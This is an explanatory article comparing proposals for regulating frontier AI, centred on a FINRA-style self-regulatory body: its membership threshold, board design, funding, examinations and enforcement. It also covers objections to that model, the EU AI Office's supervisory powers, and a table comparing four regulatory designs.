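FINRA regulates stockbrokers under the SEC. It is a self-regulatory organization, meaning a private industry body whose rules bind its members. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces the idea of a similar body for AI to his own proposal that April. Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body to be working by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it.

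Under Google's proposal, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States.

Thomas gives most of the institutional detail missing from the other versions. Any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. He argues that the SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory organizations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber and biological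 threats.

Thomas regards the board as probably the most important choice. Member companies would elect some of the governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than company-elected ones. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Only the board could remove its members, which he sees as the best available protection from political interference now that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

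The organization's technical staff would draft the rules, but none could take effect without the agency's approval. The agency could request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the organization's draft was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the industry writing rules after the first set. Courts also require this kind of government control, because the Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give private bodies.

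A model would have to pass safety tests before use, even if the developer meant to use it only internally. Examiners, separate from the people who design the tests, would carry out ongoing audits of the choice of training data, the training and the monitoring after release. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, the agency and then a federal court. The organization could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and suspensions of models already in use.

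Thomas proposes funding the organization through a charge on companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. This would make the organization less dependent on any one developer. It could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let ordinary agencies do. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the organization to sign off on tests. An officer who lost that licence for hiding a problem would have trouble finding similar work, so officers would have a reason to resist pressure from their employer.

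Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud providers could offer a foreign closed model only if the organization had certified the version sold in the United States. The agency would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and a business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could get round these limits. The register would do more to control what American businesses run than to prevent a dangerous model from spreading.

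### Objections to industry self-regulation

The Council on Foreign Relations supports a FINRA-style body in principle but worries about industry funding, which it compares to banks paying credit-rating agencies to assess their investments before the 2008 crisis. It therefore proposes that neutral sources fund the standards that define "safe" and that the industry fund only shared testing equipment.

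A majority of independent governors may not be enough either. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors need only two public governors to vote with them to win. The Council describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' own interests gradually move the board away from the public's priorities. Thomas's rule that industry governors must approve each independent governor would help produce respected candidates, but it would also let the industry block those it expected to be troublesome.

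FINRA's history partly supports the sceptics. In 2009 a committee of its board reviewed why its examiners had missed Allen Stanford's investment fraud, and found that they had received credible warnings from several sources years earlier. Government supervisors have missed frauds too, as the SEC did with Bernard Madoff's, so the Stanford case is better evidence against relying on a single examiner than against using private examiners.

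The law also limits how fast a private body can act. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI organization that tried to shut out a developer on its own authority might face the same obstacle. Thomas's division of labour, in which the government agency suspends models, would reduce this risk but make emergency action depend on officials whom the president controls.

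As the Council observes, no FINRA examination of a stockbroking firm has ever produced a national security asset, whereas a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. Government testing sites and staff with security clearances could help keep such findings secret, but they would make the body look less like a private industry organization.

Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same funding, salaries and speed as a self-regulatory organization. He argues that it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations. His best argument is therefore about what Congress is likely to pass. A full self-regulatory organization would still need a statute, but he thinks the president could start with a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate on national defence without breaking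 competition rules.

### European supervision without a licence

The EU already has binding rules for frontier models but does not require a licence. A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks that could affect the whole EU market, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can put the model on sale without waiting for the Commission to respond.

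Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself through an API or by examining its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

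The code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their legal duties. Signatories state in advance which risks they will accept, explain in a report why a model meets those criteria, and give the report to the AI Office. They must update the report if a change undermines the explanation, and must provide an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

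As in bank supervision, the AI Office can investigate a company and must act if it wants something to stop. But it does not keep teams inside the companies, most of which do their main work in the United States. It will usually learn of a problem from a report, an incident or an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly it will use them.

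### The leading designs compared

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Thomas's FINRA-style body | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | None; developers may offer early access | Registration of large developers, but no approval of models | Safety tests before release or internal use | None; the developer notifies the Commission |
| **Continuing powers** | None | Private verifiers; emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Examinations throughout a model's life; fines and suspension | Demands for information, evaluations, restriction, withdrawal and fines |
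| **Standard** | A secret threshold for hacking ability | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Rules that the body writes and the agency approves | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Disclosure** | No public results required | Public reports with redactions; verifiers' files exempt from information requests | Left open | Full reports to officials; public summaries in some cases |
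| **Response to a material change** | None specified | A new public report; a verifier's warning if its earlier finding no longer holds | Left open, though examiners could order more tests | Under the code, an updated report |

Only Thomas's design would clearly keep a model out of use until it passed a test, but he doesn't say how much a developer could change the model before it had to be tested again. The FRONTIER Act covers changes in more detail. It counts a new feature or fine-tuning method as a substantial modification if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and it requires the Under Secretary to write detailed criteria within 180 days. But a developer can meet its duty under the Act by publishing a report on the same day as the change.

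None of the four designs requires separate approval for publishing a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it names the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. An emergency order would also cover altered versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. Congress could close part of this gap with a short amendment requiring very large developers to obtain a favourable opinion from the verifier and the Under Secretary's consent before publishing their weights.
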